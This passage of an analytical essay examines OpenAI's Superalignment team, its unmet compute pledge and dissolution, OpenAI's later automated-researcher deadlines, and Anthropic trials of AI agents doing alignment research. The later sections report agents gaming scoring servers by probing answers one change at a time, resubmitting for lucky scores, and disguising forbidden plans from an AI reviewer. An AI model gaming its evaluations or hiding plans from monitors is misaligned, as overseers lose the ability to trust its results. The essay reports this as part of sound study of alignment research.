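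These three studies and the weak-to-strong paper all concern how a person or a weaker model can judge a stronger one, whether by learning from its criticism, making its work easier to follow, looking inside it or relying on how it generalizes. The research is fairly coherent for ten months' work by about 25 people. Burns and colleagues also presented their work as a way to align the automated researcher in OpenAI's plan.

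Much of this focus predated the deadline, however. Leike and several colleagues had published work on AI-written criticism in 2022, and the study of GPT-2's neurons also came before the pledge. Weak-to-strong generalization is the best candidate for something the new team started, but the paper gives no timetable or estimate of how much of the problem should be solved by 2025 or 2026. The deadline may have made people work faster or drop less promising projects, but published papers contain little evidence of abandoned projects.

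Judging by its published research, the team seems to have had the freedom that Leike said it would have. Habryka had predicted that OpenAI would confine it to commercially useful work. A critic that finds bugs has clear commercial uses, but extracting 16 million features from GPT-4 had no obvious ones in 2024, and the weak-to-strong methods did not work well on the preference data that OpenAI would have most wanted to save money on.

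Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, also co-wrote the full report on Anthropic's experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, with Wen, Qiu and colleagues. After the OpenAI team ended, they continued working on the same question at Anthropic, a competitor, without the 2027 deadline.

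## The missing compute and the end of the team

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, more than three years before its deadline. Within days, people who knew the team's work told a reporter that the team had received only a small part of the compute OpenAI had promised. The size of the shortfall depends partly on what the promise meant, which people had understood in several ways from the start.

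### What a fifth of the compute meant

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Taken literally, "to date" fixes the amount at 20% of the capacity OpenAI had bought or contracted for by July 2023, so later purchases would not add to it.

Some of the press took the pledge to be larger than it was. On the day of the announcement, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms research team to tackle dangers of AI ‘superintelligence’* (2023) reported that the team would get 20% of the infrastructure available to OpenAI over the next four years, which would include later purchases. Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* described the pledge as 20% of the company's "compute resources", without the words "to date". Even *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the Fortune article that revealed the shortfall, called the promise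 a fifth of OpenAI's "then-available" resources before quoting the exact text. That wording leaves out hardware on order, which Leike had said counted as secured.

A hypothetical example shows how far apart these readings are. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute, to use at 25 units a year until July 2027. The company keeps buying more, and its actual use triples every year, from 25 units in the first year to 75, 225 and 675, for a total of 1,000 units.

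| What the team gets | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 100 secured units, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The same 20 units, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| A fifth of everything the company uses | 5 | 15 | 45 | 135 | 200 |
| For comparison: the whole company's use | 25 | 75 | 225 | 675 | 1,000 |

On the literal reading, the team's 20 units are 2% of what the company uses over the four years. If OpenAI spreads them evenly, they make up 20% of its compute in the first year, about 7% in the second, 2% in the third and less than 1% in the last. On SiliconANGLE's reading, the team gets ten times as much.

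One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never specified how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

The first two of these may be the same promise, stated as percentages of different totals. In the example, 5 units a year is 20% of the 25 units secured for that year and 5% of the original 100. But if "5% a year" meant 5% of each year's secured capacity, the team would get only 1.25 units a year, a quarter as much.

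Leaving most of the compute to the end could be reasonable, since hardware on order can't run experiments until it arrives. A team with a fifth of the secured compute might start small and grow as the chips came in, but it should still have had about a fifth of whatever secured hardware was running.

### How much the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute. The team drew on the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and got far less than 20%. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known inside the company as "flex" compute, for new projects, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was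 among those making the decisions. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

All of them said that the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That alone doesn't show that the team was behind schedule. In the invented example, a team that got its 5 units a year on schedule would have had only about 4 of the 100 units when OpenAI dissolved it after ten months. To tell whether the real team was behind, one would need to know its share of the compute the company was using at the time.

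In the New Yorker article that Mowshowitz quotes, four people who worked on the team or closely with it said that its resources were between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". If the percentages count chips rather than computing power, the team's share of computing power was even smaller.

In the example, 1% to 2% of the first year's 25 units is 0.25 to 0.5 units. An even schedule calls for 5 units, so the team would have received between a twentieth and a tenth of that amount. SiliconANGLE's more generous reading also calls for 5 units in the first year, a fifth of everything the company uses. The two readings differ only from the second year, and OpenAI had dissolved the team by then. Even the least generous reading of "5% a year" calls for 1.25 units, at least two and a half times what the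 team would have received.

These calculations assume that OpenAI's use in the first year was close to what it had secured for that year. If it used more, 1% or 2% of its use would be a larger amount. But for that share to reach 5 units, the company would have had to use 250 to 500 units that year, ten to twenty times what it had secured.

This arithmetic rules out every reading of the promise except one in which nearly all the compute comes in the fourth year, because that schedule sets no minimum for the first. Kahn's source mentioned this as a possible meaning of the promise but did not say that OpenAI planned it. If OpenAI had intended to deliver most of the compute after July 2026, it would have needed to keep a team to receive it.

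Nearly all the evidence for the shortfall comes from anonymous sources. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI had been making departing staff sign agreements that let it take back this equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about that provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was fixing its paperwork.

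The sources therefore had a good reason to stay anonymous, but as a result outsiders cannot tell whether the New Yorker's four sources were also among Kahn's six. If they were, the two articles are much less independent than they look. Most of these people were probably also sympathetic to the team. Leike spoke publicly but more mildly, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" without giving a percentage.

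OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and neither did McGrew or Murati. In the New Yorker passage, OpenAI disputes a narrower claim, the researchers' belief that it was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. The passage also says that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. This is a paraphrase, so her exact words might have been more qualified. If it is fair, though, one of the executives who decided on the team's requests did not think OpenAI could keep its promise.

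I think all this is good evidence of a large shortfall, but the 1% to 2% figure is only an estimate by people who may not have seen the company's full accounts.

### From the board crisis to the dissolution

When OpenAI announced the team, Sutskever, one of its two leaders, was already considering acting to remove Altman as chief executive. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his May 2026 testimony that he had considered this for at least a year before November 2023, and that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying".

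On 17 November 2023 Sutskever and other board members dismissed Altman. According to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026), OpenAI's president, Brockman, then resigned, Microsoft moved to hire Altman, and hundreds of employees threatened to quit. By 20 November Sutskever had changed sides. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that he "deeply regrets" his role and was threatening to leave unless the board resigned. He later testified that he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board.

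Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI, although he did not formally leave for another six months. According to some reports, he was still leading the team remotely. Kahn's sources denied this, saying that after Thanksgiving he had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it. They thought he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Five of them said the shortage got worse after the board crisis, but another said it had been just as bad from the beginning.

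Leike and the rest of the team carried on, publishing the weak-to-strong paper and launching the grants programme in December. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal described Altman's plan for a $5 trillion to $7 trillion chip venture. According to the New Yorker article, Altman insisted at an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in", and Leike sent a message urging him not to falsely suggest that they had approved the plan.

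Metz (2024), in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, reported Sutskever's departure on 14 May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". But Leike, who resigned the same week, wrote on 17 May that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, "until we reached a breaking point". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, also quote his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by asking the remaining employees to change the company's culture.

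OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports OpenAI's explanation that it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams and had begun to do so "weeks ago". If that is accurate, OpenAI had started to break up the team before either leader announced his departure, so the resignations can't be the only reason it ended.

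Altman first responded that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". On 18 May Brockman posted a longer reply that he and Altman both signed. They thanked Leike, said OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, and wrote that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". They called for a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to make future models safe. Neither Kahn nor Axios quotes anything from the reply about the missing compute.

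More researchers left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, estimated that the company's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He had left in April, so this was not a firsthand count, and his figures covered more people than the Superalignment team.

The names in Goldman's article are firmer evidence. Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu had all left OpenAI by late August. Counting Leike and Sutskever, at least five of the twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper had left less than nine months after publishing it. John Schulman had also left, so none of the three people who wrote OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan (Schulman, Leike and Wu) still worked there.

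Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products. He said he couldn't speak for everyone, but he suspected many shared his view that the company was fairly close to building AGI and wasn't ready for it. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

### Where the people and the work went

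While Leike and Kirchner continued their research at Anthropic, Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* quotes his explanation for leaving OpenAI, from a deposition in October 2025: "I had a big new vision". Investors valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025, according to Observer, which calls it secretive. Its only goal is safe superintelligence. Sutskever had put his name to a four-year deadline for much the same ambition at OpenAI, but the new company has given no public date for reaching its goal. Outsiders therefore can't say whether it is running late, and they have very little by which to judge its progress.

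Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the researchers who stayed at OpenAI moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. In May 2024, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions. The Indian Express' *After superalignment and AGI Readiness, OpenAI shutters the mission alignment team* describes this committee, led by Altman, as the team's replacement. But the committee makes recommendations and doesn't run experiments, so any remaining research from the team had to continue elsewhere in the company.

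OpenAI later closed other teams, which added to the impression that it had given up on alignment research, though those teams had different jobs. The AGI Readiness team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and was particularly worried about a few companies controlling too much of the technology. Rosie Campbell, a member, testified in 2026 that she was told at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve the team. Its staff could look for other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and left.

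According to the Mendocino Voice's (2026) report of her testimony, she also dated the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, which conflicts with the reports from May of that year. Either she or the newspaper may have confused the two closures.

OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024, under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Despite its name, the team promoted OpenAI's mission, and OpenAI called it a "support function" that helped employees and the public understand that mission. Its closure is therefore weak evidence about research on aligning superintelligence.

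A fourth group, the preparedness team, assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name "roon" denied that the company had abandoned alignment. In a 2026 post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the OpenAI alignment team he belonged to was "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs" at the company. He added that when OpenAI dissolves a team, the reason usually has more to do with people than with the work. His colleagues were looking for deceptive behaviour in models, training models to confess to misbehaviour, and monitoring the reasoning models write out before they answer. He considered this work as relevant to existential safety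 as the original team's had been.

roon was a member of the team, so he was in a good position to know but also had an obvious reason to defend it. He gave no figures. His claim could be true even if everything Kahn's sources said is true, because OpenAI's total compute may have grown so much since the pledge. In the invented example, the literal pledge equals only about 2% of the company's compute in the third year and less than 1% in the fourth. A group with a modest share in 2026 could therefore have more computing power than the pledge would have given Superalignment, but that would not make up for the experiments Superalignment could not run in 2023 and 2024.

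Mowshowitz accepted that OpenAI does a lot of worthwhile alignment research. He described most of it as "mundane alignment", which improves current or near-future systems in the hope that the methods will carry over to much more capable ones. He didn't think this had ever been a viable path to aligning superintelligence, and he said the same of the original team's work. Roon has a fair case for continuity, since catching deceptive models was part of the 2023 plan. But neither man mentioned the 2027 goal, and a large alignment group is not necessarily trying to solve the problem by a particular date.

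When the New Yorker's reporters asked to interview people working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the reporters that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

### What the Musk trial added

Several of the people in this dispute testified in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. The case was not about the compute promise, and the judge warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

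Murati could have cleared up the most, since she reportedly told Leike that the pledge was unrealistic. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) covers her recorded testimony. She said that Altman told different people opposite things and undermined her in her job, but that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive because OpenAI was at risk of falling apart. The article doesn't mention the team's compute. Neither does Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, which reports Altman's argument that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

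Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI needed a great deal of compute for commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer was about the whole company and doesn't help establish what share the Superalignment team received.

The jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May 2026. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the verdict was advisory and that the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims. The ruling did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promise to the team. The most useful testimony on that question was Sutskever's account of how long he had been thinking about removing Altman. The next most useful was Campbell's remark that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on products while she worked there.

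### Why OpenAI did not deliver

A few days after the team ended, the law professor Peter Salib tried to find the cause by elimination in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024). He considered whether the team had become obsolete, perhaps because OpenAI had already solved alignment or had realised that it would never build anything dangerous. He rejected this because Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to prestigious work on making AI more capable instead of leaving. He also thought that honest disagreement about the risk would not excuse a company for closing such a team after ten months. He concluded that either OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously or the people leaving were deluded.

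Salib's argument leaves out the ordinary ways organisations break promises. Sutskever had tried and failed to dismiss his chief executive, which was reason enough to leave, whatever the company thought about safety. Salib also assumed that serious safety researchers would leave the best place to do their work only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned that work. But Leike continued similar work at Anthropic, so leaving OpenAI did not mean giving it up. His resignation is strong evidence that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders, but weaker evidence about why they refused him compute.

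One explanation is that OpenAI never put the promise into its budget. The team had no agreed formula for the 20% and, as Kahn reported, had to compete for compute every quarter like other teams. Suppose a manager has 100 chips to hand out and requests for 150. If 20 are already reserved for one team, she divides the other 80. If the company has only told the public that the team matters, she has to weigh its request against all the others every quarter. This explanation fits what Kahn's sources described and would account for their uncertainty about what the 20% meant. An internal document from July 2023 that assigned the team a definite amount would count heavily against it.

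Losing Sutskever plausibly made the team's compute shortage worse. The best evidence is that five sources said the shortage grew after November 2023. The dissenting source matters a lot here, because his absence can't have caused a shortage that came before it. Quarterly figures would settle the disagreement. If the team had 8% of OpenAI's compute in October 2023 and 1% the following February, Sutskever's absence probably caused most of the shortage. If it had 1.5% in both months, the shortage had some other cause. Even then, his absence might explain why nobody could fix it and why the team was so easy to close.

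Leike and Campbell both pointed to products. Safety researchers can't use chips that are serving customers or training the next model for sale, and demand for ChatGPT was growing. But a general shortage would have hurt other research teams too. To show that OpenAI put products ahead of Superalignment in particular, one would have to compare how often managers refused extra compute to that team and to teams whose work was closer to a product. OpenAI denies keeping its better hardware for profitable work, and its records could support or refute this.

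Murati's reported explanation was that OpenAI had promised too much. On the literal reading, the promise was hardest to keep at the start, when it required a fifth of the company's compute, and would have become easier every year if OpenAI kept growing. OpenAI may have already planned to use nearly all its secured capacity for other things when it made the promise, which would make the pledge unrealistic. But Mowshowitz was annoyed by this excuse, because OpenAI had chosen the number itself. The excuse also can't explain a share as low as 1% or 2%, since a company that couldn't spare 20% might offer 10% or announce that the rest would come later.

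Managers were refusing the team's requests for compute while its share was far below 20%, so lack of demand did not cause the shortfall. Even so, 25 people may not have been able to use a fifth of OpenAI's compute, at least in the first few months.

The last explanation is **a disagreement over method**. Altman and Brockman wanted safety work to stay close to the models OpenAI was building, while Leike's team was preparing for systems that did not yet exist. On this view, OpenAI moved its effort to research its leaders found more useful. That would fit both the integration that began "weeks ago" and roon's claim that OpenAI had a large alignment group.

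The difference in method may be smaller than it sounds, however. The team's published research consisted largely of experiments on GPT-4 and smaller models, and Leike had wanted to work closely with the people building the next model. He described the dispute as one about the company's core priorities, which suggests that he and OpenAI's leaders disagreed about how much the work mattered as well as how to do it. Budget figures from after May 2024 would also help explain the dispute. If the same kinds of experiment quickly received more compute under new managers, the problem was probably with the team or its leaders. If they received no more, OpenAI probably valued the research less than it had said in public.

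Several of these five causes probably worked together. I find the missing budget allocation the most convincing, because it explains why OpenAI's managers could take the compute without openly breaking a rule. The other four explain why they might have wanted it for something else. Sutskever's influence might have protected the team for a while, but only as long as he and Altman were on speaking terms.

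## OpenAI's deadlines for an automated researcher, 2025 to 2028

Seventeen months after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, it set dates for building the kind of system the team's plan had depended on. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, announced target dates of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first target.

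### Two dates and several definitions

Altman was firmer at some points in the livestream than at others. He called the two dates "plausible" but the objectives the "core thrust of our research program", Engadget reported. Asked when AGI would arrive, he said the term had become overloaded. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he would rather build a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 and "define what that means". A reporter for The Information took Pachocki's version as a "very specific prediction".

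OpenAI was sensible to replace AGI with a narrower goal, because people disagree so much about what AGI is that nobody could tell whether a company had reached it on time. But the narrower goal needs a stable definition, and OpenAI's definitions changed. The Decoder reported in October 2025 that Pachocki wanted the intern to speed up human researchers significantly, and the 2028 system to be fully autonomous and run its own research projects.

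In spring 2026 Pachocki discussed both systems with the journalist Will Douglas Heaven. A summary of Heaven's article, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, describes the intern as able to work "independently" on tasks of a few days. The 2028 system would consist of many agents working on problems too large or complex for people. Pachocki did not expect AI to be as smart as people in every way by then, and did not think it needed to be.

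On 6 September 2026 OpenAI defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It now described the 2028 researcher as working "under human supervision". The word "independently" in the spring definition may have been Heaven's or the summary's, so its absence in September doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard. The difference still matters because OpenAI's figures support the September definition much better than the spring one.

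### The evidence for the intern

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, the figure that attracted most attention. OpenAI added up the hours its coding agents ran and converted them into eight-hour days. Before June, agents had logged fewer workdays than humans. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautioned that the number may sound like three extra researchers for each person. It measures only running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a fix that never works adds as much as one that succeeds.

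The number of experiments is a closer measure of actual research. In August 2026 each active experimenter ran more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly, which would have let people run more experiments even without agents.

Some less formal evidence is more persuasive. Researchers were posting fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting, probably because people were getting help elsewhere. But fixing infrastructure is only part of research, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. That share is hard to interpret, because a plan takes fewer words than a program.

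The most direct evidence is how often agents succeeded. OpenAI had an AI system classify past sessions by how long the task would have taken a person and whether the agent completed it. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once.

An intern who needs some advice during a day's work can still be useful, so this is compatible with the September definition, though it fits poorly with the word "independently". Four to eight hours is also at most one working day, while the definition includes tasks that take a few days. OpenAI noted that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex.

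OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. If 50 of 100 sessions succeed, 30 fail and 20 are unclear, the calculated success rate is 50/80, or about 63%, but the true rate could be from 50% to 70%.

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published its own assessment. The complaint is fair, and outsiders can't check from the published averages how the classifier judged individual sessions. To its credit, OpenAI described its methods, called its measurements preliminary and published the figure on human help, which it could have left out.

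### Naam's fifteen minutes

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, drew a much less impressive conclusion from the same data by counting only the tasks that agents finished without help. They succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was, by his estimate, roughly 15 minutes for January to July, and about the same for July alone.

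Estimates based on benchmarks had been much higher. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam used another benchmark index to extrapolate a figure of about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the figure from OpenAI's own research.

Naam's flat line and OpenAI's rising success rates can both be right. If agents complete 40 of 100 tasks in January and 60 in July, with only 20 done alone each time, they have become more useful but not more independent.

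Independence matters because research consists of many tasks in a row. If a project had 20 steps and an agent had an 86% chance of getting each one right, it would have about a 5% chance (0.86²⁰) of getting them all right. This estimate is too low if agents can notice and fix their own mistakes, as they often can.

Naam's 15-minute figure probably understates what agents can do alone. A researcher steps in when it saves time, even if the agent would eventually have succeeded, and she may give vague instructions or change her mind. Benchmark tasks usually come with complete instructions. Naam acknowledged that the figures weren't directly comparable, but he thought the gap was too large for that to explain.

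Naam's reading barely weakens the intern claim as OpenAI worded it in September, but it casts more doubt on the March 2028 deadline. If an independent research project takes a person a month, or about 160 hours, the length of task that agents can handle alone would have to double more than nine times in the 20 months after July 2026, or about once every two months. By Naam's reading, it did not double once in the first seven months of 2026.

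There is evidence, though, that AI can speed up research before it can finish projects alone. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a report on Anthropic in which METR guesses that AI accounts for most, perhaps 80%, of the recent acceleration in the company's progress. METR relied on private data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability, so outsiders can't easily check this either. Naam had noted that Anthropic's chart of its research showed Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks but completing none autonomously.

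### What the new goals are for

In 2023 OpenAI planned to use an automated researcher to align superintelligence. By 2025 it was setting dates for one that would advance AI in general. OpenAI gave as one reason for building such a system that it could also work on safety or alignment. The new goals mainly concern ordinary machine learning research, which Leike's team had left to others.

| Part | 2023 pledge | Research intern | Automated researcher |
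|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment | Well-defined research tasks under human direction | Progress on deep learning and alignment under human supervision |
| Date | July 2027 | September 2026 | March 2028 |
| Resources | A fifth of the compute secured by July 2023 | OpenAI's main research programme | OpenAI's main research programme |
| Test | Convince the machine learning and safety community | OpenAI's own measurements | Altman said OpenAI would define it |
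| Accountable | Leike and Sutskever, who left in May 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI |

The difference in resources may matter most. The Superalignment team had to ask managers for compute that others wanted, whereas coding agents are both research tools and products that OpenAI sells. OpenAI reused the 3.1 figure in an essay about what its customers can afford to do. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports the new dates alongside a far larger spending plan. OpenAI would have had good commercial reasons to pursue the intern without a deadline, so meeting that date is weak evidence that setting a deadline can protect unprofitable work.

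Leike wanted the automated alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, so that it could spend the final year before the 2023 pledge's July 2027 deadline on superintelligence. OpenAI now expects its automated researcher in March 2028, eight months after that deadline. Leike's system did not have to be fully autonomous, so an earlier version might be enough. But if his plan needs the 2028 version, it would arrive too late to help meet the deadline.

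Automating AI research could also lead to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. In the post that announced the intern, OpenAI admitted that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full RSI with aligned systems. It set no date for learning how to take the process further safely, although it had set one for the automated researcher. OpenAI said that it could not assume alignment would keep pace, and that more capable systems might be harder to monitor. It also said that it would slow or stop if it could not make a system safe enough, as it had with some training that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki warned of the dangers and called for a slowdown at around the same time.

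### AI agents on weak-to-strong supervision

Anthropic has come closest so far to the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI proposed in 2023. In an April 2026 trial by Wen and colleagues, AI agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model, while two human researchers recovered 23%. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace. They shared a forum, a store of code and a server that scored their results. They worked for a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

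People gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as interpretability or giving some training examples more weight. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers. The agents also did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps.

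In one unusual method, an agent trained the strong model on only half of the weak supervisor's labels. The agent chose them partly by checking whether texts that the strong model represented as similar had the same label. If a text is labelled "unhelpful" but most similar texts are labelled "helpful", its label is more likely to be wrong. The method recovered 75% of the gap.

The best method carried over well to mathematics, recovering 94% of the gap, and less well to code, where it recovered 47%. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but worsened the results on code.

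The disappointing test on Claude Sonnet 4 is weak evidence about the agents' best method, which, judging by the full report, remains untested at that scale. Anthropic says it tried their most effective method, but the full report says the method tested was a different one, which had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models. That method improved the larger model's score by half a point, which could have been chance.

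The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one ignored the supervisor and chose the most common answer to each question, which was usually right. Others used the scoring server to find correct answers by changing one answer at a time. In a test of 1,000 questions, if accuracy rises by 0.1 percentage points after a change, the new answer is right. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, but they caught and disqualified the entries that used them.

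Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that the real question was when machines could propose their own research directions, because that was the only meaningful part people had played. This understates people's role, since they also chose a problem with a single numerical measure of success, built the tests and caught the cheating.

### Ten known alignment failures

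In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a wider set of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known faults, including deception, power seeking, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the fault out of an open model with two to seven billion parameters.

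An agent first read a survey of earlier research and the results posted by the other four agents. It chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before testing it, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. An AI monitor then checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. If the code passed, the agent had about 30 minutes on one processor to train the model, and a separate program scored the result. The agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

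For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this number over three to five benchmarks, so they couldn't do well by working only on the easy ones. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If a method makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, its score is zero.

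The best methods closed 96% of the gap on reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of the goal), 82% on deception, 41% on power seeking and 26% on sycophancy. On four of the ten faults, more than half of the gap remained. All the winning methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. In another, week-long experiment, agents reduced all ten faults together in a 72-billion-parameter model.

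Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had published on at least one of the faults. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

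The comparison was uneven, as the three researchers acknowledge. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven faults, every human idea either failed to score above zero or impaired the model's general abilities, problems that a few trial runs might have revealed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 tries. If 150 methods all had a true score of 50, and measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 58 by luck alone. The unseen benchmark is better evidence that the improvement was real. A fair comparison would let people run experiments for two days too.

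The researchers then gave agents the human ideas as starting points, and this did not improve the results. Starting points from people had helped a great deal in the April trial, but those were vague and differed from one another, while each one in August was a particular idea that the agent had to implement first. The August agents had also read a survey of the human literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which was already common in that literature. On Clark's question, the result suggests that agents can choose among known methods without a person's advice, but it is weaker evidence that they could start a new field.

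The researchers found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Some agents also tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so the count would leave out any kind of cheating it fails to notice.

The last experiment comes closest to the chain of models in OpenAI's 2023 plan. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable on a general index. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and reached 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

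That is a striking result for so little data, but the early version already had some training relevant to alignment, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### Failures without a benchmark

A second version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. "Well-characterized" is an important restriction, since every fault in the study already had a name, a literature and several tests. Such a study misses behaviour like the April agents' tricks, which nobody had written a test for because they were unexpected.

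The length of each attempt also matters. Five agents could make about 150 attempts in two days because each attempt took half an hour of training. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked for days. If each attempt took a week, the same five agents would need 30 weeks to make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

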